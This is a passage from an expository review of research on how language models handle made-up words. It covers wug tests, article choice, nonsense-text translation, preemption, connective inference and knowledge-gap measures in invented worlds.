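In a comparison of 2,835 rare English words, people rated words that divide into known parts, such as "precancellation", as more familiar than words that don't. GPT-J gave the divisible words slightly lower probabilities, in line with their slightly lower frequency in the Pile, its training data. Its probabilities evidently reflected how often each word occurs, and recognizable parts didn't raise them.

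The evidence for choosing between rules and analogy comes from one model, GPT-J, and covers one pair of endings in one language. For GPT-4, the analogical model that counts tokens beat the corresponding rule learner by one word for "-ive" and two for "-ous", margins too small to decide between them. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data, so the comparison models had to learn from the Pile instead. Current models are far larger than GPT-J and may form these nouns differently. The method can be applied to any newer model whose developer publishes the training corpus.

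### Wug tests across languages

Most wug tests of language models check something simpler, whether the model gives a form that speakers would accept. In *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*, Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) tested the ChatGPT of that time in English, German, Tamil and Turkish. They made their English items by changing one or two letters in 50 irregular verbs, and 28 volunteers supplied past tenses. For "veed", people offered "veeded", "ved" and "vode". The most common answer was regular for every item, even though all the items came from irregular verbs.

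ChatGPT did worse than programs built specifically for inflection, particularly in English. It also treated some nonce words as if they were similar real words, which the researchers call a real word bias. This bias was stronger in languages with more training data.

The scores depend heavily on how many human answers count as correct. Weissweiler and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the k most common human answers. As Dang and colleagues point out, ChatGPT's accuracy in German was 62% under the strictest scoring (k = 1) and 86% under the most lenient (k = 5). Percentages from different wug tests can therefore be compared only if the tests accept the same range of answers.

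Dang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in six languages to see whether accuracy depends on the number of inflected forms a language has, how unpredictable those forms are, or the language's share of the training data. Only unpredictability was linked to accuracy (p = .02). Share of the training data made no detectable difference (p = .59).

This result is surprising, but Vietnamese may explain much of it. Vietnamese had the smallest share of the data (0.03%), the lowest unpredictability and the highest accuracy, but a model can often be right in Vietnamese by repeating the nonce word unchanged. Among the other five languages, Romanian had both the least data and the lowest average accuracy. The data shares were estimates taken from the older GPT-3.

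Some errors occur when a model likens a new word to words in the wrong language or to the wrong known word. Asked in Vietnamese about the nonce verb "bing", a model answered "binged", which follows English grammar. For "tass", it gave the German plural "Tassen", which belongs to the real word "Tasse" (cup).

### Does the amount of data matter more than grammar?

Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, which tested plurals in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. For each language, they made 30 nonce nouns by changing the first consonant of real ones, such as "bocket", "capkin" and "rospital". In a typical prompt, a "sottle" appeared in a garden yesterday and another appeared today, and participants had to say what there were now two of. Forty native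 speakers of each language took the test, as did GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Grok 3, DeepSeek, Mistral and BERT.

The table leaves out BERT, which scored close to zero in every language. BERT is an older model that fills a blank with a piece from its existing vocabulary, so it could hardly have produced a new plural. The complexity score comes from a database of grammatical features, and the last column ranks the languages by the other five models' accuracy.

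| Language | Speakers | Complexity score | Human accuracy | Rank by model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5 billion | 0.29 | 84.8% | 2 |
| Spanish | 488 million | 0.41 | 95.7% | 1 |
| Greek | 12 million | 0.49 | 94.8% | 3 |
| Catalan | 8 million | 0.42 | 90.9% | 4 |

Overall, the five models did about as well as people. GPT-4, DeepSeek, Grok 3 and Mistral all scored 100% in Spanish. In English, the models did significantly better than the human participants.

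The English result partly reflects the answer key. Pantelidou and colleagues accepted only the regular plural, "sunguses", and marked "sungi" wrong. But the word comes from "fungus", so "sungi" is a sensible analogy with "fungi". Some people also lost points for typing errors or for reading the question as a yes-or-no question, mistakes unrelated to whether they know how to form a plural.

To explain the language models' scores, the researchers compared two statistical models, one based on a language's number of speakers and one based on its grammatical complexity. They used the number of speakers as a stand-in for the amount of training data, which the developers don't publish. The model based on speakers fit better, with a value of 277.9 against 290.7 on a measure where lower is better.

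The strongest support for their view comes from Spanish and Catalan. These languages have almost the same complexity score, but Spanish has about 60 times as many speakers, and the models did significantly worse in Catalan. However, the Catalan test may simply have been harder. Some Catalan plurals require spelling changes (the plural of "fronja" is "fronges"), which both people and models often missed, while the Spanish items were all regular. The complexity score covers grammar in general and doesn't measure how hard these particular plurals are to spell.

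The number of speakers is also an unreliable guide to the amount of text, as Pantelidou and colleagues acknowledge. Basque has about 800,000 speakers and Swahili 150 million, yet Wikipedia has six times as many articles in Basque. Four languages are also too few to separate two explanations. The analysis predicts that, of two languages with similar numbers of speakers, models will do better in the more complex one, probably just because the models did better in Greek than in Catalan.

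So the claim that data matters more than grammar is plausible but unproven, as is the opposite claim from Dang and colleagues. A cleaner test would be to train copies of one model on different amounts of text in the same language, which would keep the grammar constant.

Neither study provides much evidence about whether models use rules or analogy. "Rospital" resembles "hospital", so a model could produce "rospitals" either by applying a plural rule or by copying the ending of "hospitals".

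### Spanish verbs: better scores, different pattern

A model can also outscore people while generalizing quite differently. Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026), in *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, studied an irregular pattern in Spanish verbs. The verb "poner" (to put) has the stem "pon-" in most of its ordinary present forms, such as "pones" (you put), but "I put" is "pongo". The same "pong-" appears throughout the present subjunctive ("ponga", "pongas" and so on), which Spanish uses after expressions of wish or doubt, among other things. Neither sound nor meaning seems to explain why the "I" form shares its stem with the subjunctive, so a learner has to pick up the pattern from the verbs themselves.

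The researchers trained small models on tables of Spanish verbs, letter by letter. Unlike chatbots, the models had read no other text. Each model received two forms of a verb, with labels such as "subjunctive" and "singular", and had to produce a third. Two of the five designs numbered the labels by their position in the input, just as they numbered the letters. The other three gave every label the same position number, because the order of the labels carries no information.

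The nonce verbs come from an experiment that Andrew Nevins and colleagues published in 2015. In it, 107 native speakers saw two forms of each of 15 made-up verbs, whose stem varied between, for example, "bus-" and "but-", and had to produce a third form. The table shows how often people and models used the stem that the "poner" pattern requires. The models in the table were trained on data in which 10% of verbs follow the pattern, which is close to the proportion in Spanish.

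| | "I" form | Subjunctive forms |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish speakers | 37% | 27–29% |
| Models with numbered labels | 47–50% | 47–50% |
| Models with unnumbered labels | 0–4% | 79–88% |

On average, speakers were right 33% of the time, while every model design scored above 40%. But people extended the pattern more readily to the "I" form, while the models with unnumbered labels almost never did. Those models had apparently learned that the subjunctive has its own stem, which is simpler than the real pattern and leaves out its strangest part, the "I" form. The models with numbered labels did about as well as choosing between the two stems at random.

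On real verbs, the models with unnumbered labels correctly grouped the "I" form with the subjunctive, so the failure appeared only with nonce verbs. When the share of training verbs with the pattern rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy on the nonce verbs fell in all five designs.

The nonce verbs may partly explain this result. Spanish has no verbs that switch between "s" and "t" in this way, so the models faced an unfamiliar consonant change as well as a new verb. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues note that their experiment can't separate these two difficulties. However, the speakers faced the same unfamiliar change and still produced a different pattern from the models.

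### Changing one property of a made-up word

All the tests so far compare a model's answers with those a theory predicts or a group of people would give. Another approach is to change something inside the model and see whether its answer changes. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, did this for the choice between "a" and "an".

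The choice between "a" and "an" depends on sound, not spelling, so we say "an hour" but "a university". A language model trained on text gets no audio of either word. Kim and Lee tested whether the embeddings of three open models, with one to three billion parameters, contain information about a word's first sound. For each model, they took about 9,000 words whose first letter and first sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", and trained a simple classifier to separate those that start with a vowel from those that start with a consonant. Such a classifier finds a direction in the embedding space along which words that take "an" lie towards one end and words that take "a" towards the other.

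The researchers then tested the classifier on exceptions such as "hour" and "university", which it had not seen. If it had only learned about vowel letters, it would have got all of them wrong. It classified 41 of 41 correctly in one model, 39 of 41 in another and 49 of 50 in the third. When the researchers removed this one direction from the embeddings, a new classifier could no longer tell the groups apart.

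This shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. For that, Kim and Lee needed words that differ in this property and nothing else, so they constructed 500 nonce embeddings per model. They started from random lists of numbers with the same average and spread as the embeddings of real words. Fresh embeddings had put T5 at a disadvantage in the hedgehog experiments, and this choice of starting numbers should make that less likely. If z is such a list and d is the direction they had found, with length 1, then

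z(α) = z − (z · d)d + αd.

The middle term removes z's existing amount of the property, and the last term adds a chosen amount, α. Like other fresh embeddings, the result has no spelling. Kim and Lee placed it in a Chinese sentence and had the model translate the sentence into English, which required the model to choose an article after "I saw".

All three models favoured "a" when α had the value typical of words that begin with a consonant, and switched to "an" as α rose to the value typical of words that begin with a vowel. Their preference for "an" was weaker, perhaps because "a" is much more common in English.

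An ordinary wug test couldn't have shown this, because a model that writes "an" before "oprill" may have used the first sound, the first letter, or the word's likeness to "April". Here, two versions of the same nonce word differed only in the amount of one property, so that property must have caused the change. The nonce embeddings were also not close to any real word. Their similarity to the nearest word in the vocabulary averaged about 0.2, compared with 0.7 for real words, where 1 means pointing in the same direction. The model therefore probably didn't copy the article of a close neighbour.

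By Albright and Hayes's criterion, this looks like a rule, since one shared property decides the answer. But an analogical model would do the same if it measured similarity only along that direction. Kim and Lee call the behaviour "rule-like" and say they don't claim the model contains a symbolic rule. The experiment shows which property the model uses, which may be more useful to know than whether to call the behaviour rule or analogy.

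A model writes from left to right, so it has to choose "a" or "an" before it has written the noun. Kim and Lee found that it prepares the noun in advance. They predicted the noun from the model's internal activity just before the article, and in the best late layers (stages of its computation), the right noun was among their top five guesses about 90% of the time. They used only passages where the model itself predicted both the article and the noun correctly, so the figure would be lower for ordinary text. When they changed the sound-related part of this activity, the model switched articles in 84–90% of cases. The same change worked 86% of the time in a model with 70 billion parameters.

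Similar directions controlled comparable choices in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French, such as between "le" or "la" and "l'" in French. But when Kim and Lee asked the English models directly whether the nonce noun began with a vowel sound, the direction had only weak and inconsistent effects on the answers. A model can use a property to choose the right word without being able to report it, so asking a model to explain its grammar is a poor way to find out how it forms words.

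Other choices of article may work differently. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) studied the German words for "the", which depend on the noun's gender and its role in the sentence. The 12 combinations of gender and role share only six forms. For example, "der" is used for both masculine subjects and feminine indirect objects. The researchers took one pair of combinations at a time and found changes to a model's parameters that would make it swap the two articles. They designed the procedure to affect only that pair, but the changes often affected other combinations too, and different swaps involved many of the same parameters.

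Drechsel and colleagues take this as evidence against a strict rule based on gender and role, and for at least some reliance on memorized associations. The result might also mean that the models have separate rules that share the components that produce "der". Since the study used only real nouns, it can't show what the models would do with a new one. A nonce noun whose gender is clear from an earlier sentence would be a good test, because the models would have no stored association between that noun and any article.

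## What can models work out about a new word from its context?

In 1903, Andrew Ingraham published an essay with the sentence "The gostak distims the doshes". Its three main words mean nothing, yet an English speaker can tell from the word order, the word "the" and the endings that there is more than one dosh and that a gostak can distim them. The speaker can't tell whether a gostak is an animal or a machine. Lupyan and Yang use the sentence to introduce their experiments on longer nonsense texts, from which recent models recover far more than grammar alone would seem to allow.

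### Grammar as a clue to verbs

Brown's "sib" experiment showed that children use grammar to tell a word for an action from a word for an object. In 1990, the psychologist Letitia Naigles found that grammar also helps them tell one kind of action from another. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (Zhu, McCoy and Frank, 2025) describes her experiment, in which children aged 23 to 27 months heard a new verb in one of two kinds of sentence. Children who heard that one person "verbed" another linked the verb to an action one person does to someone else, such as pushing her into a squat. Children who heard that two people "verbed" together linked it to an action such as waving an arm.

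Children use the sentence structures around a verb to learn what it means, which linguists call syntactic bootstrapping. They may need to, because watching the scene is often little help. For example, a parent may say "Let's see if Granny's home!" while reaching for the phone. In a 1999 experiment, adults watched silent videos of mothers playing with their children and guessed which word the mothers were saying. They guessed 45% of the nouns correctly but only 15% of the verbs. Other adults, who were given only the sentence structures, guessed 52% of the verbs correctly.

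Zhu and colleagues tested whether small language models rely on grammar in a similar way. They trained models on about three million sentences spoken to children, and on two altered copies. In one, they shuffled the words of each sentence. In the other, they kept the word order but replaced words around each verb, so that "eat your supper" became "eat your one". Shuffling did more damage to the models' choice of verbs, while replacing the surrounding words did more damage to their choice of nouns.

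Training on shuffled text and testing on normal sentences would by itself lower scores for both nouns and verbs, so it doesn't explain why the two differed. The experiment used real words and measured whether a model picked the right one for a sentence, which is only indirect evidence about meaning.

### Translating nonsense back into English

Lupyan and Yang's translation test gives a model much less information. Their program reduced each content word to its base form, replaced the base with a random item from the ARC Nonword Database, and put the original ending back. "A boy walked into a store to buy some gum" became "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe to glarn some scrill". The program kept numerals, punctuation, capitals and function words, such as articles, pronouns and prepositions. It used the same nonce word for the same original throughout a passage, so a reader could tell when a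 word was repeated.

The main test had 150 passages, 50 each from podcast transcripts, screenplays and fiction. GPT-5.1 translated them, and Lupyan and Yang turned each translation and its original into lists of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity was 0.59. Even two unrelated stories score well above zero, so the researchers also compared each translation with a random passage of the same genre, which gave an average of 0.43. The difference of 0.16 is far too large to be due to chance, and it is a better measure than the 0.59 of how much specific meaning the model recovered.

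The scores are a weak measure of whether the details were right. One sentence described an old mare grazing in a pasture. Given only that sentence, the model wrote about a woman pacing about a small room, which scored 0.37. When the model also had the text that followed, it wrote about a young person playing. That translation still didn't mention a horse, but it scored 0.64, above the average for the main test. Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that between about 0.3 and 0.7, the measure can't distinguish a translation with the right gist and wrong details from one with the wrong gist and some right details.

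A Gemini model filled such a gap in a passage about US law, which originally said that federal courts had stopped Massachusetts from enforcing a law about hearing aid labels. The model correctly worked out that a federal law had overridden a state law about product labels, but it said the products were cigarettes. The grammar supports the legal conflict but not the choice of product. By the definition used so far, the cigarettes are a confabulation, though the prompt's instruction to be specific encouraged it.

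The most surprising result was that GPT-5.1 translated passages with every content word replaced by "BLANK" as well, on average, as passages with nonce words. For example, the claim that federal law has priority became "BLANK BLANK has BLANK over any BLANK BLANK's BLANK". Results varied more with "BLANK", and some passages became unrecoverable while others became much clearer. Removing auxiliary verbs, prepositions, punctuation, or capitals and numerals instead made translations reliably worse.

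Recurring words were easier to translate in the nonce version, and the blanks hide which words recur, so the blanks should hurt performance. Perhaps strange strings distract models, as they seemed to distract T5 in the hedgehog experiments, and removing them made up for the lost information. The experiment can't confirm this, but it does show that function words, endings and punctuation carry much more information about a passage's topic than most people would guess.

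Only reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did the task well. People find such texts nearly impossible, but they may learn more from them than they realize. In an earlier study by Lupyan and a colleague, adults once heard or read a 600-word children's story in nonsense words. When asked what "stronk" meant, 38% of them correctly chose "an insect" from a list, compared with none of the people who hadn't heard or read the story.

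### Did the model recognize the text?

GPT-5.1 translated a nonsense version of a passage from *Great Expectations* almost perfectly, including the phrase "My father's family name being Pirrip". The nonsense version had "Strizz" in place of "Pirrip". The model could not have worked out the original name from grammar, so it must have retrieved it from memory. It recovered the passage this well only when the text kept its original punctuation and capitals.

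Lupyan and Yang tested whether good translations usually depend on the model having seen the text. They assembled nine pairs of passages, each matching a text from a source in OpenAI's training data, such as Wikipedia, with an unpublished student essay on the same topic, of similar length and vocabulary. The familiar texts scored 0.69 on average and the essays 0.61, a difference that was not statistically reliable (p = .75). Nine pairs are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for familiar texts, but the model could clearly still translate the essays. One scored 0.92, while the Wikipedia text on its topic scored 0.54.

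That essay is strong evidence that the model did not retrieve the text itself, but it does not rule out retrieval of facts about the film the essay describes. The film's main character is called Chow Mo-wan. In the nonsense version he is "Wourge Phrear-gwurr", and the model's translation calls him "Chow". The model had apparently recognized the plot and supplied the name from what it had stored about the film. Identifying a film from little more than grammar is impressive, but the model could then use stored facts in the rest of the translation.

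Matching passages by topic controls for whether the text was in the model's training data, but not for whether other training text covered the same subject. Unpublished stories about invented people and events would control for both. If the model still identified who did what to whom, it couldn't be filling in a plot from its training data.

### Stretching a word's meaning

"She drank the bottle" makes sense because the verb leads us to take "bottle" to mean its contents. Linguists call this coercion. Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, tested it with nonce words. In one item, the model has to choose the more natural of two texts. In the first, Jim rinses a glempkit, puts it on the stove, corks it and lifts it by the rim, so it must be a container. Then he "sipped the glempkit". In the second, he blends, squirts, dissolves and spreads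 some tropmir, and then he "chipped the tropmir".

Two human annotators chose the sipped container in 94% of the 60 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 75%, and the open model Qwen3-32B gave that container the higher probability in 85%. Smaller models ranged from 49% to 65%. The preference may come partly from the verbs, since sipping is more ordinary than chipping. Scoring the final sentences without the earlier ones would show how much the models learned from the context.

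English speakers also use nouns as verbs, as in "to knife someone". In *Verbing Weirds Language (Models)*, Mortensen, Izrailevitch and colleagues (2024) asked five models questions such as whether a person who asks you to "day it" wants you to day it. The models did about as well with nonce words as with real words in unusual roles. But a model can answer by comparing the two halves of the question, without assigning the word any meaning, so this test is less demanding than the glempkit one.

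### Knowing what not to say

Speakers also learn to avoid phrases that would make sense. We say "the sleeping cat" and "the cat that was asleep", but rarely "the asleep cat". Other adjectives, such as "afraid" and "awake", behave the same way. Nobody teaches children this restriction. One explanation, called preemption, is that people who keep hearing "the cat that was asleep" where "the asleep cat" would have fitted infer that the shorter phrase is wrong.

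Bonial and colleagues tested whether models extend the restriction to new adjectives such as "asneld", with words such as "blelming" as controls. The table shows how often people and three of the models put each kind of adjective before the noun. The human figures come from a 2011 experiment by Jeremy Boyd and Adele Goldberg.

| | Real, like "asleep" | Real, like "sleeping" | Nonce, like "asneld" | Nonce, like "blelming" |
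|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5% | 97.5% | 70% | 57.5% |

With real words, all three models avoided putting adjectives like "asleep" before a noun. With nonce words, people still avoided "the asneld cat" to some extent, a gap of 26 percentage points, but no model showed a gap in that direction larger than 7.5 points. When asked, the models could sort the nonce adjectives into the two classes almost perfectly, grouping "asneld" with "asleep", but this had little effect on where they put the words.

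The comparison with people is imperfect because Boyd and Goldberg's participants produced their own sentences, while the models chose between written ones. There were also only 40 items, so GPT-5.4's 10-point difference in the wrong direction amounts to four items. The results are better evidence that the human pattern is missing than that any model reverses it.

The models did better with a restriction based on meaning. English allows "sold her sister the document" but generally avoids that structure with verbs about moving something along, so "pulled me a trailer" sounds odd. Bonial and colleagues introduced nonce verbs in sentences that showed they meant either selling or transporting. GPT-4o-mini preferred the "sold her sister" structure for 35% of the selling-type verbs and 12.5% of the transporting-type verbs, and GPT-5.4 for 32.5% and 20%. Most other models showed little or no difference.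 So some models can extend a restriction to a new word, at least when the restriction depends on the word's meaning.

### Do models learn from what they never see?

Evidence from real words seems to favour preemption. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, compared pairs such as "donated the library the books" and "donated the books to the library". For each verb v, they calculated

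ΔS(v) = S(unusual sentence) − S(usual sentence),

where S is the average of −log₂ p per word, so an unlikely sentence has a high S. For 80 verbs, the values from Meta's Llama 2 7B correlated strongly with human preferences (r = 0.79). The difference was also much larger for verbs with one dominant alternative structure than for equally common verbs without one (2.36 against 0.91), as preemption predicts.

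Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, point out that ΔS can mislead when the training data changes. Removing examples of "made me laugh" makes that phrase less likely, so its S rises and ΔS falls, even if S for "laughed me" stays the same. They therefore measured S only for the unusual sentence.

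One study trained small models on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. For each of six verbs, including "laugh", "cry" and "sneeze", it used two versions of the training text. One version left out every sentence like "Tommy made me laugh", and the other left out the same number of other sentences with the verb. If seeing "Tommy made me laugh" teaches a model to avoid "Tommy laughed me", an effect called preemption, the mistake should become more likely when the "made me laugh" sentences are removed. Instead, it generally became less likely.

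Wang and colleagues think the models treat the two structures as similar rather than competing. Many verbs allow both, as in "She boiled the water" and "She got the water to boil", so seeing one structure may make the other more likely. When the researchers removed such sentences for all verbs at once, they found a weak effect in the direction that preemption predicts. They tested only one sentence pattern and one model design, so other restrictions may work differently.

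Bonial and colleagues cite this result as support for their own, but the two results match only loosely. Their "asneld" test asks whether a restriction extends to a whole class of words, and Wang and colleagues did find a little preemption across many verbs. In both studies, models learn less from the absence of a phrase than people apparently do. That doesn't conflict with the strong results for familiar verbs, because a model can avoid "donated the library the books" without having learned to by preemption.

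### What follows from "because" and "although"

Small connecting words can also reveal facts about an unknown thing. Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) built *WUGNECTIVES*, a set of 8,880 test prompts, to see whether models pick up such facts. In one group of prompts, a speaker expresses a preference, and the model has to say whether wugs have some property:

| Sentence | Are wugs leafy vegetables? |
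|---|---|
| Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | Yes |
| Because I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | No |
| Although I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | No |
| Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | Yes |

A model that ignored the first word and answered "yes" after "love" and "no" after "hate" would get every "because" sentence right and every "although" sentence wrong.

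Brubaker and colleagues tested 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. On "because" and similar words, 13 of them scored at least five points above chance. On "although" and similar words, all 17 were at chance overall, and they often fell below it when "although" or "even though" opened the sentence. Models that sometimes overlooked the word's effect would produce this pattern. The researchers acknowledge that in some contexts an "although" sentence wouldn't support the intended conclusion. This might explain a few of the errors, but probably not a failure this general.

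A model could score well on some prompts about the order of events by using a shortcut, without understanding the sentences. A program that always chose the event mentioned first would score 92.5% on sentences like "Wugfest happened before Daxday", but only 56.4% on sentences with words like "after". A high score on "before" sentences alone would therefore be poor evidence that a model understands them.

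With real words, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale", scores were higher and larger models did better. With nonce words, size made no clear difference. A test using only real words would have suggested that larger models understand "because" better, when they may just know more about the things named. One model with extra training in reasoning did best on most of the nonce items. It reached 82% on sentences like "I like wugs, for example, daxes are nice", which implies that daxes are wugs, but like the other models it did poorly on sentences with "although". The leading models of 2026 are much larger than any of these and may not have the same trouble.

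### Can a wug fly if it is a robin?

If a model learns that daxes are a kind of wug, it should be able to apply what it knows about wugs to daxes. Psychologists call this property inheritance. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) tested it in *COMPS* with items such as "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." For each item, they checked whether

log p("can fly" | "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug")

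was higher than the same quantity with "penguin" in place of "robin". In a harder version, they added a second invented animal, "A dax is a penguin", and checked whether the model attributed flying to the wug or the dax. The table gives the average accuracy of 22 older models, where chance is 50%.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real animals: "A robin can fly" | 67.1% |
| One invented animal | 68.9% |
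| Two invented animals, the irrelevant one first | 59.2% |
| Two invented animals, the irrelevant one last | 47.2% |

When a prompt contains only one invented animal, a model can ignore the wug and just associate "robin" with "fly". That association doesn't help once a second animal is added, because the prompt then contains both "robin" and "penguin". Scores fell when the second animal was added, especially when the irrelevant animal was next to the question. GPT-J, the model from the "-ity" and "-ness" experiment, scored as low as 26 points below chance, which suggests that it favoured whichever animal came last.

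Even the 68.9% overstates how often the models applied what they knew. When a model got the fact about real animals wrong, it still gave the right answer about the invented animal 41% of the time. A model that doesn't favour robins over penguins as flyers can't be applying that knowledge to a wug. Misra and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on only the items where the model got the real-animal fact right, and the second animal still lowered it.

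The researchers had used known nonce words, including "wug" and "blicket", so they repeated the test with newly generated ones. The overall results were similar, but changing the supposedly meaningless word changed the models' choice 20% of the time. An experiment that relied on a single nonce word could therefore easily mislead.

A follow-up, *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (2024), added instructions and solved examples to the prompt, which improved the models' answers, though inconsistently. But if the right answer in every solved example is the first invented animal, a model can take a new shortcut and pick the first animal in the question too. Testers can prevent this by putting the right answer first in the examples and last in the question.

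### Learning that shape matters

Young children who learn a name for a new object tend to extend it to objects of the same shape, not the same size or texture. This tendency lets them learn a word from one example. In a 2002 study, 17-month-olds who spent eight weeks learning names for objects grouped by shape began to extend the names of other new objects by shape too.

In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether models with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters could learn that shape defines nouns and apply this to new ones. The training sentences were of the form "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where "mundi", "zeppo" and "frell" stand for a shape, a colour and a texture. All blickets had the same shape but varied in colour and texture, and the same was true of 31 other nouns. The models always preferred the right shape for trained nouns, but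 for new nouns they chose correctly 50–52% of the time, which is chance. Cacioli concludes that they had memorized the examples without learning that shape defines the nouns.

The main test can't establish that. The model had to choose which of two shapes went with a noun it had never seen, and it was given no example. Even someone who knew that all zulls share a shape would have to guess which shape.

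A follow-up did provide an example, "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing". The correct shape word's average rank among the model's predictions then improved from 5.65 to 4.28, but it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The example apparently made the shape word more likely in general, without linking it to zulls.

This is a fairer test, but it has the same problem as the hedgehog experiments. Training had never adjusted the new nouns' embeddings, and the model's internal activity was almost identical for all of them (a similarity of about 0.999, where 1 is identical). If the model could barely tell "zull" from the other new nouns, it could hardly link a shape to zulls. When Cacioli gave the new nouns the embeddings of trained ones, the model's activity for them became as distinct as it was for trained nouns. Repeating the one-example test with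 such embeddings would show whether the models had really failed to learn about shape.

Another of the experiments gives better evidence of shallow learning. Some nouns were defined by texture instead of shape, and in training they appeared with particular wording. The models chose the right texture 98–100% of the time when the test sentence included that wording, but only 14–24% of the time when given the noun alone. They evidently relied more on the wording than on the noun, although a general tendency to predict shapes may also have lowered the second score.

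### Using a definition is not the same as keeping it

A model that reads "A wug is a robin" and infers that a wug can fly is using information in its prompt, and its parameters do not change. In a new conversation without that sentence, it has no record that a wug is a robin, unless the developer has added a system that saves notes and adds them to later prompts.

Models can use quite complex information from context. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave several models the rules of invented languages but no examples of correct output. Many of the rules conflicted with the usual patterns of natural language. The models' answers shifted toward what the rules required, and some translations matched the answer key exactly, though performance varied widely between models. They also compared mentioning something in the prompt with telling the model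 to use it. This comparison helps rule out the general effect seen in the zull example, where a word becomes more likely just because it has appeared.

These results show how well a model can use a description that is in its context. The small models trained on child speech or on blicket sentences show what a model can learn from training, which changed their parameters so that they no longer needed the sentences in context. A model may be good at one and poor at the other. To find out whether it has learned a new word, a tester has to train it on text containing the word and then test it without that text.

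## Do models reason worse when real names are replaced with invented ones?

Suppose someone asks a model, "Who gave his name to the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born?" The model can work this out in two steps. Reynolds was born in Vancouver, and Vancouver is named after George Vancouver. But the answer may also have appeared in its training data. Researchers test how much stored facts help by asking the same question about an invented world, in which Derek Veylan was born in Metronis, a city named after Altheon Metronis. The question requires the same two steps, and any accompanying documents are identical except for the names.

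Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, call the difference between the two scores the knowledge advantage gap:

KA = P(real) − P(invented),

where P is the model's score on each version. Suppose a model answers 100 such questions without any documents and gets 40 right with real names and none with invented ones. KA is then 40 points. This tells us what the model knows, but not how well it reasons, since nobody could say where Derek Veylan was born without being told. Now the tester adds documents that contain every fact the model needs, and the scores rise to 85 and 80. KA falls to 5 points. Only these last 5 points could show that the model reasons worse about unfamiliar things, because it now has the same information in both versions.

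A model can have a small gap because it does badly on both versions. One that gets 30 questions right in each version has no gap, but it is much worse than the model that got 85 and 80.

### A parallel world

Gu and colleagues built their two worlds from Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and organizations. A language model gave each named thing a new name of the same type, such as a city name for a city. Related names had to change together, so if Toronto became Metrovale, the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. The researchers moved all dates by 39 years, which kept their order and the intervals between them. They left out figures such as heights, because a mountain 8,848 metres high is recognizable as Everest under any name.

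A model then wrote documents about the invented world. The researchers swapped the real names back in only afterwards, so that the model couldn't add facts it had stored about the real world. Finally, they told a model that the names were false, asked it to guess the real subject of each page, and threw out every page it guessed correctly. This left two matching sets of over 6,000 documents.

The researchers set two tasks. The first has 1,200 questions like the one about Derek Veylan, each combining two to four facts from different documents. In the second, which has 1,000 routes, a model starts on one page and has to reach a target page by following links in at most 30 steps.

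The table shows how GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored on the questions. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

| What the model received | Real names | Invented names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| Documents from one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Documents from repeated searches, with reasoning in between | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
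| All the necessary documents, among irrelevant ones | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |

The two search methods, which developers call retrieval-augmented generation, retrieve information from documents rather than from the model's memory. A single search raised both scores but widened the gap, partly because its top five results included 56% of the necessary documents when the names were real and only 45% when they were invented. The search system uses a language model to index the documents, and it apparently handles unfamiliar names less well.

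When GPT-5-mini had all the documents it needed, the gap reversed slightly. The reversal was larger for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (−4.9) and for two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b (−9.2) and gpt-oss-20b (−10.3). Gu and colleagues suggest that with real names, stored facts distract models from the documents. Scoring may also contribute, because a model that has read a lot about New York might answer "New York City" where the answer key has "New York" and lose points for the extra word. An invented city usually has no name other than the one in the documents. These results give no evidence that models reason worse about invented things once they have the facts.

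The link-following task seems to give a different result. When GPT-5-mini saw only the links on each page, it reached 50.8% of its targets in the real world and 19.8% in the invented one. With the full text of each page, it reached 52.3% and 30.6%. All six models that Gu and colleagues tested still did worse in the invented world when they had the full text, by 9 to 22 points.

But the page text doesn't make the two versions equal, because it doesn't reveal where the links lead. One model trying to reach the page on the Brussels metropolitan area reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium, so its page probably links to pages about Brussels. The model had not yet visited any page that mentioned Belgium. In the invented world, no stored fact could help it. The gap in this task therefore shows how useful prior knowledge is, and a person who knew Belgium would have the same advantage.

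### When the document contains the answer

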